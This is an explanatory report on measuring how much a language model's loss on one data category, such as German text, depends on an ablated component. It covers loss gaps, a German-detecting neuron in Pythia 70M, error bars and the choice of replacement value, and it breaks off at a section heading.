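# Measuring how much a model's low loss on one kind of data depends on a component

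## What does it mean for low loss to depend on a component?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text, so low loss means good prediction. Large models predict many kinds of text well, including German prose, Python code, numbered lists and passages repeated many times in the training data. To find out which of a model's many separable components its predictions of German depend on, researchers *ablate* (disable) one component, leave the rest unchanged, and measure how much the loss on German rises. Low loss on German depends on a component if ablating that component raises the loss.

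The experiment belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes why the field adopted it. Earlier researchers had plotted which input words a network weighted most heavily and treated the plots as explanations. Then several groups found that they could change those weights drastically without changing the predictions, and that removing heavily weighted words often made little difference. Researchers could not determine what a network's output depended on just by observing it, so they began to intervene in its computation.

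### Loss and perplexity

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which a model reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The loss at one position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In this example, the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82, if the next token is "all", and −ln 0.08, or 2.53, if it is "that". The loss is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

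For a whole set of text, the loss is the average over positions:

$$L(M, D) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in D} \ln p_M(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here M is the model, D is the set of token positions being scored, N is their number, and the last term is the probability that M gave to the true token given everything before it. The logarithm is natural, so the loss is in nats. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so comparing results across papers requires checking the unit.

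*Perplexity* is the average loss on another scale. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka defines it as the exponential of that loss, exp(L). A model would have a perplexity of 20 if it spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens at every position and the correct token was always among them.

A model's loss is always measured on some particular text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared measure for AI developers and published figures for the company's models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that those figures cover 13 models on one fixed dataset, which was drawn from OpenAI's codebase and kept out of training. The figures don't show how well any of the 13 predicts German. Different text calls for different knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin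 note that completing "The square root of 4 is" takes arithmetic, while naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* takes a fact about literature. An average over all text mixes these together, so the experiments described here measure loss on one kind of text at a time.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of layers. For every token position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as a representation of the token itself (the embedding). Each layer adds its output to this vector, so at any depth the vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running total the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, a final step turns it into probabilities for the next token.

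Each layer holds two kinds of machinery. The first is a set of *attention heads*, which move information between positions. At position i, a head computes

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where x_j is what the head takes in from the stream at position j, and A_ij is the weight that the head gives to position j. The two matrices W_V and W_O determine what it copies from there and in what form it adds the result at position i. The second kind is the *MLP block* (for multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time and cannot look back at earlier ones. An MLP block consists of *neurons*. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, its activation, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number.

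Setting aside some constant terms, the stream at the top of the stack is therefore a plain sum:

$$r_{\text{final}} = \text{embedding} + \sum \text{attention heads} + \sum \text{MLP blocks}$$

Textbooks usually describe the heads of a layer as a single joint operation that stacks their results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is mathematically the same as running each head separately and adding up the outputs. Each head therefore has its own term, as does each MLP block and neuron, and an experimenter can overwrite that term alone.

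Ablating a component means replacing its term with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zeros or the component's average output over many texts. Whatever a component adds to the stream stays available to every later layer, as *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) stresses for both heads and neurons, so ablation also changes the inputs and outputs of later components. Some of these may normally cancel the missing term, since Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads and neurons clear out what earlier ones have added. The measured increase in loss therefore reflects the response of the whole remaining network.

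It is hard to infer a component's role from its place in the stream without running an experiment, because neurons have to share the stream's dimensions. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By Elhage and colleagues' count, the neurons below the halfway point of a 50-layer model outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1, so they can't each have a dimension to themselves.

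Researchers also differ over which unit to remove. Most work treats attention heads and MLP blocks as the basic parts, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), while some newer work uses single neurons or *features*. A feature is a direction in activation space that seems to represent something, such as "this text is in French". Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express each of the model's internal vectors as a combination of a few directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes heads and neurons, which are parts of the architecture, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. An experimenter can ablate either. Below, *component* means any part of the network that an experimenter can intervene on separately, including a direction.

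### The loss gap

A *data category* is a set of examples or tokens that a stated rule selects. The rule may select whole documents (German newspaper articles) or single tokens (each number that continues a numbered list). In a token-level category, the model still processes the full document, but only the selected tokens count toward the average loss. The rule needs to be stated because borderline cases can change the result. For example, if the category includes German articles full of English quotations, the loss partly measures how well the model predicts English.

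The *loss gap* for a component c on a category D is the loss with the component ablated minus the loss with the model intact:

$$\Delta(c, D) = L(M \text{ without } c,\; D) - L(M, D)$$

Suppose a researcher ablates one attention head and runs the original and ablated models on the same German and English texts. The numbers that follow are invented.

| Invented example | Loss, intact | Loss, ablated | Loss gap | Perplexity |
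|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.00 nats | 3.30 nats | 0.30 nats | 20.1 → 27.1 |
| English | 2.80 nats | 2.81 nats | 0.01 nats | 16.4 → 16.6 |

On German, perplexity rises by 35 percent, and the geometric mean probability of the right token drops from 5.0 percent to 3.7 percent. On English, perplexity rises by 1 percent. The gap is also the logarithm of the ratio of the new perplexity to the original, so a gap of 0.30 nats means a 35 percent rise whether the model started at a perplexity of 20 or 5.

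Real results can look much like this. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ablated the two features most specific to a language at a given layer and measured the change in loss on that language and on others. The loss rose far more on the target language, by an amount that varied a good deal from layer to layer. *LangFIR* (2026) reports the same pattern for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, except that ablating the English features barely changed the loss on English in most layers. Llama predicts English well, so it almost certainly has machinery for English even though the loss barely changed. The paper's tentative explanation is that information about English is mixed up with general concepts and spread over many features, so removing two of them does little.

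### Where the method comes from

This reasoning is older than computers: neurologists infer what a brain region does from what patients can no longer do after an injury to it, and geneticists disable a gene to see how the organism develops without it. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, brought the word "ablation" into the field from biology in a 1975 tutorial on speech recognition systems. Engineers had designed every part of those systems, but nobody could tell how much each part contributed to overall performance. Removing parts was a way to find out, provided that the system still ran without them, but many AI programs of the period stopped working when any part was missing.

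Kadem and Zheng trace the systematic ablation of attention heads to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 tested the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model from Google, by setting their outputs to zero and recording the drop in accuracy. Most heads mattered little. Some research still uses the medical vocabulary. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) "lesions" the parameters tied to one language, then checks how well the model's internal states still match brain recordings from speakers of English, French and Chinese.

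### Four claims that one number cannot carry

People use a figure like the invented head's gap of 0.30 nats on German to support at least four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

**The trained model uses this head on German.** Of the four claims, this one is closest to the measurement. A substantial gap is good evidence for it, unless the replacement value has put the network in a state that never occurs in normal operation. In that case, part of the damage comes from giving later layers unfamiliar input. A small gap cannot show that the model makes no use of the head, because another component may do the same job. Kadem and Zheng give the case of two such components, where removing either one alone does little harm but removing both does a lot. The researcher therefore has to ablate combinations as well.

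**The head serves German in particular.** The English result supports this claim, but it is only one comparison. The same head might handle Dutch, long compound words, or anything that is not English. Stronger support requires gaps on many other categories, including those closest to German, and a *matched control*, which is an ablation of a random set of components of the same number and type. The brain-recording experiment shows how much the choice of categories matters. Ablating the English-specific or the French-specific parameters disturbed the match with both English and French speakers more than the match with Chinese speakers. If the experiment had compared French only with Chinese, the French-specific parameters would have looked more exclusive to French than they are.

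**Ablation cannot show that the model needed the head to learn German.** It disables the head in a trained network, whose other parts developed with the head in place and came to rely on it. If the head had been absent from the start, training might have put the same function somewhere else. To test the claim, a researcher has to train a second model without the head and compare the two models' losses on German. The biological precedents differ in the same way, since an injury affects a developed brain, whereas an animal bred without a gene grows up without it. The two kinds of experiment are easy to confuse because in much of machine learning, an "ablation study" means training a new model without some design feature. In this report, ablation always means intervening on a model after training.

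A loss gap on German text does not show that German training data produced the head's contribution. The gap is measured on test text, which need not resemble the training text that shaped the head. A head that matters for German could owe its behaviour to Dutch web pages or translated manuals. Evidence about the origin of that behaviour has to come from training. Researchers can remove certain documents and train the model again or, since retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, estimate what would have changed if they had.

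## How is the experiment run?

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studies one neuron that detects German in Pythia 70M, a model with six layers and 70 million parameters that the research group EleutherAI released for interpretability work. The result is early and the model is tiny by current standards, but the study is a good worked example because it goes through nearly the whole procedure and repeats the measurement at many points in training.

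### Choosing the text and recording the loss

The researcher first chooses a category of data and a sample of text to represent it. Quirke and colleagues took 2,000 examples each in German and English from the proceedings of the European Parliament. The Parliament publishes in many languages, so the two sets are close in subject and style and differ mainly in language. However, a result on parliamentary speeches may not hold for German novels or chat messages.

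The text should also be held out from training, because otherwise low loss may partly reflect memorised passages. Quirke and colleagues call their examples validation sets, but they drew them from the Pile, the dataset EleutherAI used to train the model. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, training covered just under one pass through the Pile, so the model had probably seen many of these speeches. This overlap would matter a great deal in a study of memorised passages, but it probably matters little here, because a model this small is unlikely to have memorised much from so little exposure and because the experiment compares two runs on the same text.

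The researcher then runs the intact model over the text and saves the loss at every token, not just the average. This lets the researcher compare each token's loss before and after the ablation, and later regroup the results by document or type of token.

### Choosing the component

Pythia 70M has about 12,000 neurons. A researcher could ablate each one in turn, but most studies first select candidates with a probe, which takes less compute. A probe is a small classifier used to predict some property of the input from the model's internal activations. Quirke and colleagues took their version from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which had used it to find neurons that respond to French, to code in the Go programming language and to US patent documents.

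For each neuron, Quirke and colleagues collected 10,000 activation values on German text and 10,000 on English. They fitted a probe to 16,000 of these values and tested it on the other 4,000. Since the probe's only input is one neuron's activation, it amounts to a threshold: on one side of it the probe answers "German", on the other "English". They scored each probe by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

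where P (precision) is the share of the probe's "German" answers that are correct, and R (recall) is the share of the German examples that it catches. A perfect detector scores 1. The best neuron was number 669 in layer 3, or L3N669, which reached 0.97.

A high score shows only that the neuron separates the two sets in the test. A neuron that responded to every language except English would score just as high. Gurnee and colleagues also found that their French neuron responds to French names in non-French text.

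### Ablating it and subtracting

The researcher then runs the model on the same text with the neuron ablated, without changing the weights. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common way to do this in software. A small function attached to each component multiplies its output at every token position by 1 to leave it alone or by 0 to remove it. The function has to act at every position because attention heads carry information forward. If the researcher ablated the German neuron only at the last word of a sentence, later layers could still pick up its signal from the earlier words.

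Quirke and colleagues fixed the neuron at its average activation on English text instead of setting it to zero, so when the model processed a German speech, the rest of the network received roughly the value the neuron normally has on an English speech. Other replacement values can give different results.

The loss gap is the average per-token difference in loss between the two runs. On German text, ablating L3N669 in the fully trained model raised the loss by over 10 percent. This is a percentage of the intact model's loss, so the corresponding rise in perplexity depends on how high that loss was. A 10 percent rise in loss raises perplexity by 22 percent if the loss starts at 2 nats and by 49 percent if it starts at 4 nats.

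Either would be a large amount for one neuron in 12,000, but the effect is much smaller in larger models. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed a French neuron at zero in Pythia 70M, the loss on French rose by 8 percent on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, which has about 524,000 neurons, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent.

Both runs must score the same fixed text, as a later study illustrates. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, made a similar replacement in Llama 3.2 1B. They took neurons that respond to Hindi in its own script but not in Latin letters, and set them to their average values on English. Perplexity on Hindi fell to 0.31 times its original value. They attributed the drop to the model switching to fluent English, which they saw in its output. That explanation works if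 they scored text that the model wrote, but on fixed Hindi text, a model that expects English should do worse. In the larger Llama 3 8B, ablating the corresponding neurons multiplied perplexity by 7.74.

### Other categories and controls

The researcher next repeats the measurement on other categories. Gurnee and colleagues did this for their neurons and found that the loss on other kinds of text barely changed. Results for a larger set of categories fit naturally in a grid. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) has one for Llama 3.1 8B. Each row is a group of neurons associated with one language or culture, each column is a set of test texts, and each cell holds the change in perplexity. If the values are large on the diagonal and small elsewhere, each group matters mainly to its own texts.

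English is a weak comparison for L3N669 in particular. The neuron's activation on English text is usually close to its English average, so fixing it at that average changes little, whatever the neuron does. Dutch or Danish text would be a harder test.

The researcher also runs a matched control to check whether ablating random components does the same damage. Verma and colleagues zeroed a set of neurons that remain associated with Hindi even when the word order is scrambled. Perplexity on Hindi rose to 2.79 times its original value, compared with 1.06 times when they zeroed random neurons. *Domain-Specific Jargon* excludes the 20 top-ranked components from the random draw, which avoids contaminating the control but makes it a little easier for the targeted ablation to do more damage than the random one.

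### How certain is the gap?

A different sample of German speeches would give a somewhat different gap, and the researcher should report by how much. It is tempting to treat every token as a separate observation, because there are so many of them. But the tokens of one speech share a speaker, a topic and a vocabulary, and if the ablation hurts prediction at one of them it will tend to hurt at its neighbours. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the same problem in test questions that share a reading passage. Applied to documents, Miller's formula for the standard error of the gap becomes

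$$SE = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{documents}} \Big(\sum_{i \in \text{document}} (d_i - \bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

where d_i is the change in loss at token i, d̄ is the average change and N is the number of tokens. If the deviations within a document are unrelated, they largely cancel in the inner sum, and the result is close to the ordinary token-level error. If they all point the same way, they add up.

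In an extreme case, a sample has 2,000 documents of 500 tokens each, and the ablation changes the loss by the same amount at every token of a document. The million tokens then carry no more information than 2,000 observations, and the token-level standard error is too small by a factor of about 22, the square root of 500. The understatement is smaller in real data, but on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 when grouping questions by passage, compared with 0.44 from the naive formula.

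Subtracting the losses token by token improves precision because it removes the difficulty the two runs share, since some tokens are hard to predict with or without the neuron. If the losses in the two runs have equal variance and correlation ρ, the standard error is √(1 − ρ) times what two unrelated samples of text would give. Ablating one neuron leaves most predictions almost unchanged, so ρ is usually very high. At ρ = 0.99, the standard error is a tenth as large.

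Another option is the bootstrap, which involves drawing documents at random with replacement, recomputing the gap, repeating this many times and reporting the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this 1,000 times, resampling matched pairs of inputs instead of documents. Its intervals treat the chosen attention heads as fixed, so they don't account for the possibility that other data would have led to different heads. To account for this, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends repeating the selection on at least 100 resamples. It provisionally counts a circuit as stable if the average overlap between selections is above 0.8, where overlap is the number of parts two selections share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

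Selection may also have inflated the measured effect of the German neuron, L3N669. Quirke and colleagues concentrated on it because it had the largest effect of the many neurons they tested, and the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. Noise probably explains little of this effect, though, since most of the other candidates had almost none. A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the component using one set of documents and measuring its gap on another.

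### Detecting German and mattering to German

Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons whose F1 score reached at least 0.85 at some point in training. They ablated each one separately, and most ablations had no noticeable effect on the loss for German or English. Many of the neurons detected German only briefly before training repurposed them, but ablating them early in training also did little harm.

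A probe shows that a neuron's activation carries information about the language. Ablating the neuron raises the loss only if later computation uses that information and cannot get it elsewhere. So a neuron may detect German accurately even though the model's predictions hardly depend on it.

The same warning applies to larger models. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) set neurons in Llama 2 7B to zero and measured accuracy on multiple-choice exams, which is a coarser measure than loss. They compared neurons chosen by how often they activate on a language, the same number of random neurons, and neurons chosen by their own method, which traces the output back through the network to estimate each neuron's contribution.

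| Neurons masked | English exam | Chinese exam | Vietnamese exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Chosen by activation on that language | 45.8% | 34.1% | 38.3% |
| Random | 42.5% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Chosen by estimated contribution | 34.8% | 33.1% | 22.3% |

In all three languages, masking random neurons did more harm than masking the neurons that activated selectively on that language. For English and Vietnamese, Le and Li's own method found neurons that mattered far more. They write that it beat the random baseline in every setting, but their figures for Chinese show the opposite. So even an estimate of contribution needs an ablation to confirm it.

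A probe's accuracy and the effect of ablation can also move in opposite directions within one model. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained Mamba, a non-transformer language model, further on a bracket-matching task and then removed one direction at each layer. Over the last four layers, the effect of the ablation shrank by a factor of about 70 while the probe's accuracy rose to 99 percent. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes a similar mismatch in networks that classify inputs, where most neurons had little impact when ablated and how selectively a neuron responded to one class was a poor guide to its impact.

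### Separating direct from indirect effects

The 10 percent rise is the neuron's total effect on German text. Part of this effect is direct, because what the neuron adds to the residual stream goes straight to the final step that produces the probabilities. The rest is indirect, because later layers also read the stream and behave differently when the neuron's signal is missing. To separate the two, Quirke and colleagues used a method from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023). The researcher runs the model four times on the same text. In the last two runs, the researcher overwrites the outputs of all later components with values saved from an earlier run.

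| Run | German neuron | Later components | Rise in loss over run 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Normal; outputs saved | None |
| 2 | Fixed at English average | Free to respond; outputs saved | Total effect |
| 3 | Fixed at English average | Overwritten with outputs from run 1 | Direct effect |
| 4 | Normal | Overwritten with outputs from run 2 | Indirect effect |

In run 3, the later layers behave as if the neuron were intact, so only the loss of its own contribution can change the prediction. In run 4, the neuron's contribution stays in place, but everything after it behaves as if the neuron had been ablated.

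A neuron's direct effect can reach only the prediction made at its own position because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, information can move between token positions only through an attention head. If the neuron's activation on the third word of a sentence influences the prediction of the tenth, that influence is indirect by definition.

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. The model computes a raw score (a *logit*) for each possible token before its final step. Changes to the stream add up in the logits, apart from a rescaling just before the end, but the loss is a curved function of the logits. Suppose that only two tokens are possible and that the correct one's logit is higher by 2, which gives a loss of 0.13 nats. If the direct and indirect effects each reduce that difference by 1, either one alone raises the loss by 0.19 nats, but both together raise it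 by 0.57. About a third of the total then belongs to neither effect alone, so statements such as "60 percent of the effect is indirect" can mislead.

For L3N669, both effects on German text were large by the end of training. To see what the direct effect consisted of, Quirke and colleagues multiplied the vector that the neuron adds to the stream by the matrix that turns the stream into logits. This gives one number per token in the vocabulary, which measures how strongly the neuron raises or lowers that token's logit. The calculation uses only the weights, so it needs no input text. They compared 188 tokens that are frequent in German with 188 that are frequent in English, excluding any that are frequent in both. The neuron strongly raised the logits of the German tokens and had almost no effect on those of the English ones, so its direct effect in German text is to make common German tokens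 more likely.

The indirect effect was more complicated. Quirke and colleagues found three-token sequences common in German (*trigrams*) that later MLP layers recognise and complete, but only when L3N669 is active. They confirmed this outside natural text by placing each trigram after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most common German tokens. When they ablated the neuron in the trained model, the loss on these trigrams more than doubled.

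That number describes 189 trigrams that Quirke and colleagues selected because the intact model predicted them well, the ablation made those predictions much worse, and the indirect effect exceeded the direct one. The trigrams show that the mechanism exists, but not how much of the neuron's effect on ordinary German goes through it. The researchers say the neuron may also take part in other circuits.

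### How the gap grew during training

EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints, or copies of Pythia 70M saved at different points in its training, so Quirke and colleagues could repeat the ablation on earlier versions of the model. The checkpoints cover the untrained model, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step up to 143,000. If the study numbers them from zero, checkpoint 10 is step 512, checkpoint 20 is step 10,000 and checkpoint 100 is step 90,000.

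The model did much of its learning around checkpoint 10, less than half a percent of the way through training by that count. Its loss on German and English dropped quickly, it learned nearly all the German trigrams, and most of the 229 German detectors appeared. L3N669 reached an F1 score of 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30.

The model's predictions did not yet depend on L3N669. Ablating it raised the loss on German by 0.4 percent at checkpoint 20 and had a negligible effect on the trigrams before checkpoint 30. The increase on German then grew gradually to over 10 percent by checkpoint 100, while the intact model's loss on the trigrams barely improved.

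The loss gap between the ablated and intact models can widen because the intact model gets better or because the ablated model gets worse. Suppose the intact model's loss on a trigram is 1.0 nats both early and late in training, while the loss with the neuron ablated rises from 1.0 to 2.1 nats. The gap grows from 0 to 1.1 nats, but the intact model predicts the trigram no better than before. This happened with the German trigrams, which the model could at first complete without the neuron, until further training rearranged the computation so that it no longer could. A large gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the component improved the model's predictions.

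It is unclear why training would create a dependence that does not lower the loss. Quirke and colleagues suspect that it reduces interference. A model has to recognise far more word sequences than it has neurons, so the neurons that respond to a German trigram probably also respond a little to unrelated text. Requiring the German signal as well would suppress the responses to unrelated text. They did not test this idea. L3N669 may still have improved prediction of ordinary German by directly boosting common German tokens. The trigram result does not rule this out, and finding out would require training a model without the neuron.

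Other studies also find that a component's role changes over training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) ablated attention heads that help two other Pythia models with ambiguous words. Ablation first had a clear effect after about 1,000 steps, and in the smaller model one head mattered earlier and its neighbour later. The short-lived German detectors have a parallel in BLOOM, a family of multilingual models. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) could identify the language of a text from any layer of the 560-million-parameter version after 1,000 steps of training. After 400,000 steps, accuracy had fallen to 57 percent at the first layer but was still high at the final layers.

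The change at checkpoint 10 may have been sudden partly because of the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. EleutherAI raised it from a low starting value during the first part of training, and Quirke and colleagues think this schedule could explain why so many abilities appeared together. It would not explain the slow growth in dependence on L3N669 that followed.

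## What should replace the component's output?

When researchers ablate an attention head, they have to replace its output to the residual stream with some other value. Later layers respond to that value as they would to any other, because a transformer has no signal for a missing component. Li and Janson (2024) measured how much the choice of value matters in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* by ablating every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019. For the median component, replacing the output with zeros did nine times as much damage as replacing it with the least harmful constant.

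### Five common choices

Let c(x) be the component's output on input x, and let $M_{c \leftarrow r}(x)$ be the model's prediction when the researcher overwrites that output with r. The methods differ only in the choice of r. Mean and resample ablation need a *reference distribution* R, the set of inputs from which the researcher computes or draws r.

| Method | Replacement r |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ |
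| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim R}[c(X')]$, the average output over R |
| Resample ablation | $c(X')$, the output on an input X′ drawn at random from R |
| Counterfactual ablation | $c(\pi(x))$, the output on π(x), an altered copy of x |
| Optimal ablation | $r^*$, the constant that does the least damage |

The optimal constant for a data category D is

$$r^* = \arg\min_r \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\; \ell\big(M_{c \leftarrow r}(X),\, M(X)\big)$$

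where ℓ measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the intact model's. No formula gives r* directly. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains the model's weights.

Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so zero ablation is equivalent to deleting the component, and mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a fixed vector. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses this to permanently remove components from GPT-2 small, leaving a smaller model that does one task.

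Zero ablation can remove something that later layers rely on, even if it carries no information about the text. For example, if a head adds nearly the same vector to the stream on every input, zero ablation removes that vector, while mean ablation keeps it. The two methods should therefore agree when a component's average output is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated grammar-sensitive units in seven models both ways and compared the drops in performance. In five of the models, where the average activation was almost exactly zero, the correlation between the two sets of drops was at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where the average often was not so close to zero, the correlation was 0.541.

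The mean may be a value that the component never produces. For example, a neuron with an activation of 0 on half of all texts and 6 on the other half has a mean of 3. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that zeros and means both take the network too far from states it can reach. This is a reason to use the component's real output on another input instead. Li and Janson answer that almost any replacement takes the network too far from such states. A neuron's value usually follows almost exactly from the values of the other neurons in its layer, so a value taken from another text is realistic by itself but doesn't fit the other neurons' values.

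### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the input that the component normally supplies to later layers. *Spoofing* is the insertion of misleading information. The replacement may make later layers respond as though the input were a different text, or it may conflict with other components' outputs and produce a combination that never occurred in training. Researchers who want to know what the component contributes are interested only in deletion.

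Replacing a component's output can insert false information as well as delete information. For example, a classifier might have two possible inputs and rely on one component to tell them apart. Normally it gives the correct label a probability of 1. If an ablation only deleted the component's information, the model should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the researcher instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

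Zero, mean and resample ablation all insert a value that does not depend on the current input. Li and Janson prove that no method of this kind can give a smaller gap than the best constant. Let g(r) be the average loss over the category when the researcher fixes the component at r. If the method draws r at random, independently of the input, its average loss is the average of g(r) over the draws, and

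$$\mathbb{E}_r\,[g(r)] \;\ge\; \min_r\, g(r) = g(r^*)$$

because an average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it. Zero and mean ablation are the case in which every draw gives the same r. The best constant also removes everything the component conveys about which input the model is processing, so any extra damage from another method must come from spoofing. Counterfactual ablation falls outside the proof because its replacement depends on x and may leave useful information in place.

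The comparison of methods used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John", the indirect object. For counterfactual ablation, the names were replaced with randomly chosen ones.

| Replacement | Average gap over 156 components | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual gaps |
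|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The correlations are better evidence for optimal ablation than its small gaps are, because the proof guarantees that those gaps will be smaller than the zero, mean and resample gaps. Counterfactual ablation changes only the names in the prompt, so it should cause little spoofing, and optimal ablation gives the most similar ranking of components. Zero ablation gives a noticeably different ranking, so the choice of ablation can affect which components look important as well as how important they look.

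These gaps differ from the loss gap defined earlier because Li and Janson compare the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The loss gap instead scores both models against the true next token. If a component adds noise that changes individual predictions but makes them no better or worse on average, ablating it produces a positive divergence but a loss gap of zero. If the component makes predictions worse on average, the loss gap is negative, whereas the divergence is never negative. Li and Janson prefer the divergence partly because it needs less data, since each text supplies only one true next token but the intact model supplies a probability for every possible next token. Their proof also works for loss on the true tokens if the researcher chooses the constant that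 minimises that loss, but the percentages in the table might then be different.

Optimal ablation can still involve some spoofing. If a component always sends a strong, specific signal, later layers may not treat any value as neutral. Li and Janson also acknowledge that the best constant might activate a mechanism the model does not normally use for the task, but they think this is unlikely for complex tasks.

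The choice of replacement can matter even more when researchers test a *circuit*, a subset of components said to carry out some behaviour, by replacing everything outside it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports tests of both kinds. Replacing the selected components with zeros, means or resampled values gave results within seven percentage points of one another. Keeping only those components and replacing the rest preserved the model's prediction in 33 percent of cases with zeros, 5 percent with means and 3 percent with resampled values. Zeros inflate the circuit's score because they also remove the components that normally push against the predicted token.

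*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies how to adapt models to languages with little training data, found a similar pattern in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Zeroing every head outside one comparison group left 70 percent of the intact model's accuracy, but zeroing the group itself lowered accuracy by less than 6 percent. A group of heads can therefore seem nearly sufficient for a task even though removing it barely lowers accuracy.

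### Which texts should the average come from?

In studies of a data category, whether an experiment shows any effect can depend on the reference distribution. For example, a hypothetical neuron has an activation of 3 on all German text and 0 on all English text. Later layers use it to recognize German, and fixing it at 0 raises the loss on German by 0.30 nats.

| Replacement | Value | Loss gap on German |
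|---|---|---|
| German mean | 3 | 0 |
| Resampled from German text | 3 | 0 |
| Best constant fitted on German | 3 | 0 |
| English mean | 0 | 0.30 nats |
| Zero | 0 | 0.30 nats |
| Resampled from an even mix of texts | 3 or 0 | 0.15 nats on average |
| Mean of an even mix | 1.5 | Unknown |

Setting the neuron to its German mean keeps the signal "this is German", so the ablation changes nothing and the neuron looks irrelevant. Setting it to its English mean removes the signal and shows the dependence. Zero does the same, but only because this neuron's activation on English is 0. If its activation were 4 on English and 7 on German, zero would match neither language. The effect of setting it to 1.5 can't be predicted from the other rows, because later layers never receive that value in normal operation.

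Optimal ablation fails here for the same reason as the German mean. Fixing the neuron at 3 exactly reproduces the intact model's predictions on German, so 3 is the best constant and the gap is zero. This is consistent with the proof that optimal ablation gives the smallest gap. The constant meets the definition because it carries no information about which German text the model is processing, but it still indicates that the text is German, which is the information the researcher wanted to remove. A constant fitted to the true tokens might lower the loss on German and make the gap negative.

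A real neuron's activation varies from one German text to another. Replacing it with its German mean gives a gap that measures how much that variation matters. The gap with the English mean also includes the effect of the signal that separates the languages. Both are reasonable to measure, but if a paper reports only "mean ablation", readers can't tell which one was measured.

Fitting the constant on a mix of German and English would stop it from simply restoring the German signal, but the result would then depend on the mix. The more German the mix contains, the closer the best constant will be to 3, and the smaller the gap on German.

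Published studies make different choices. Quirke and colleagues fixed their German neuron at its average on English text. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* replaced the outputs of heads with their averages on the source language, the language the model was being adapted from. It used zeros only as a check and described them as harsher. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used zeros in its main experiments, then repeated those experiments with averages over altered versions of each task's prompts.

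### Patching in two directions

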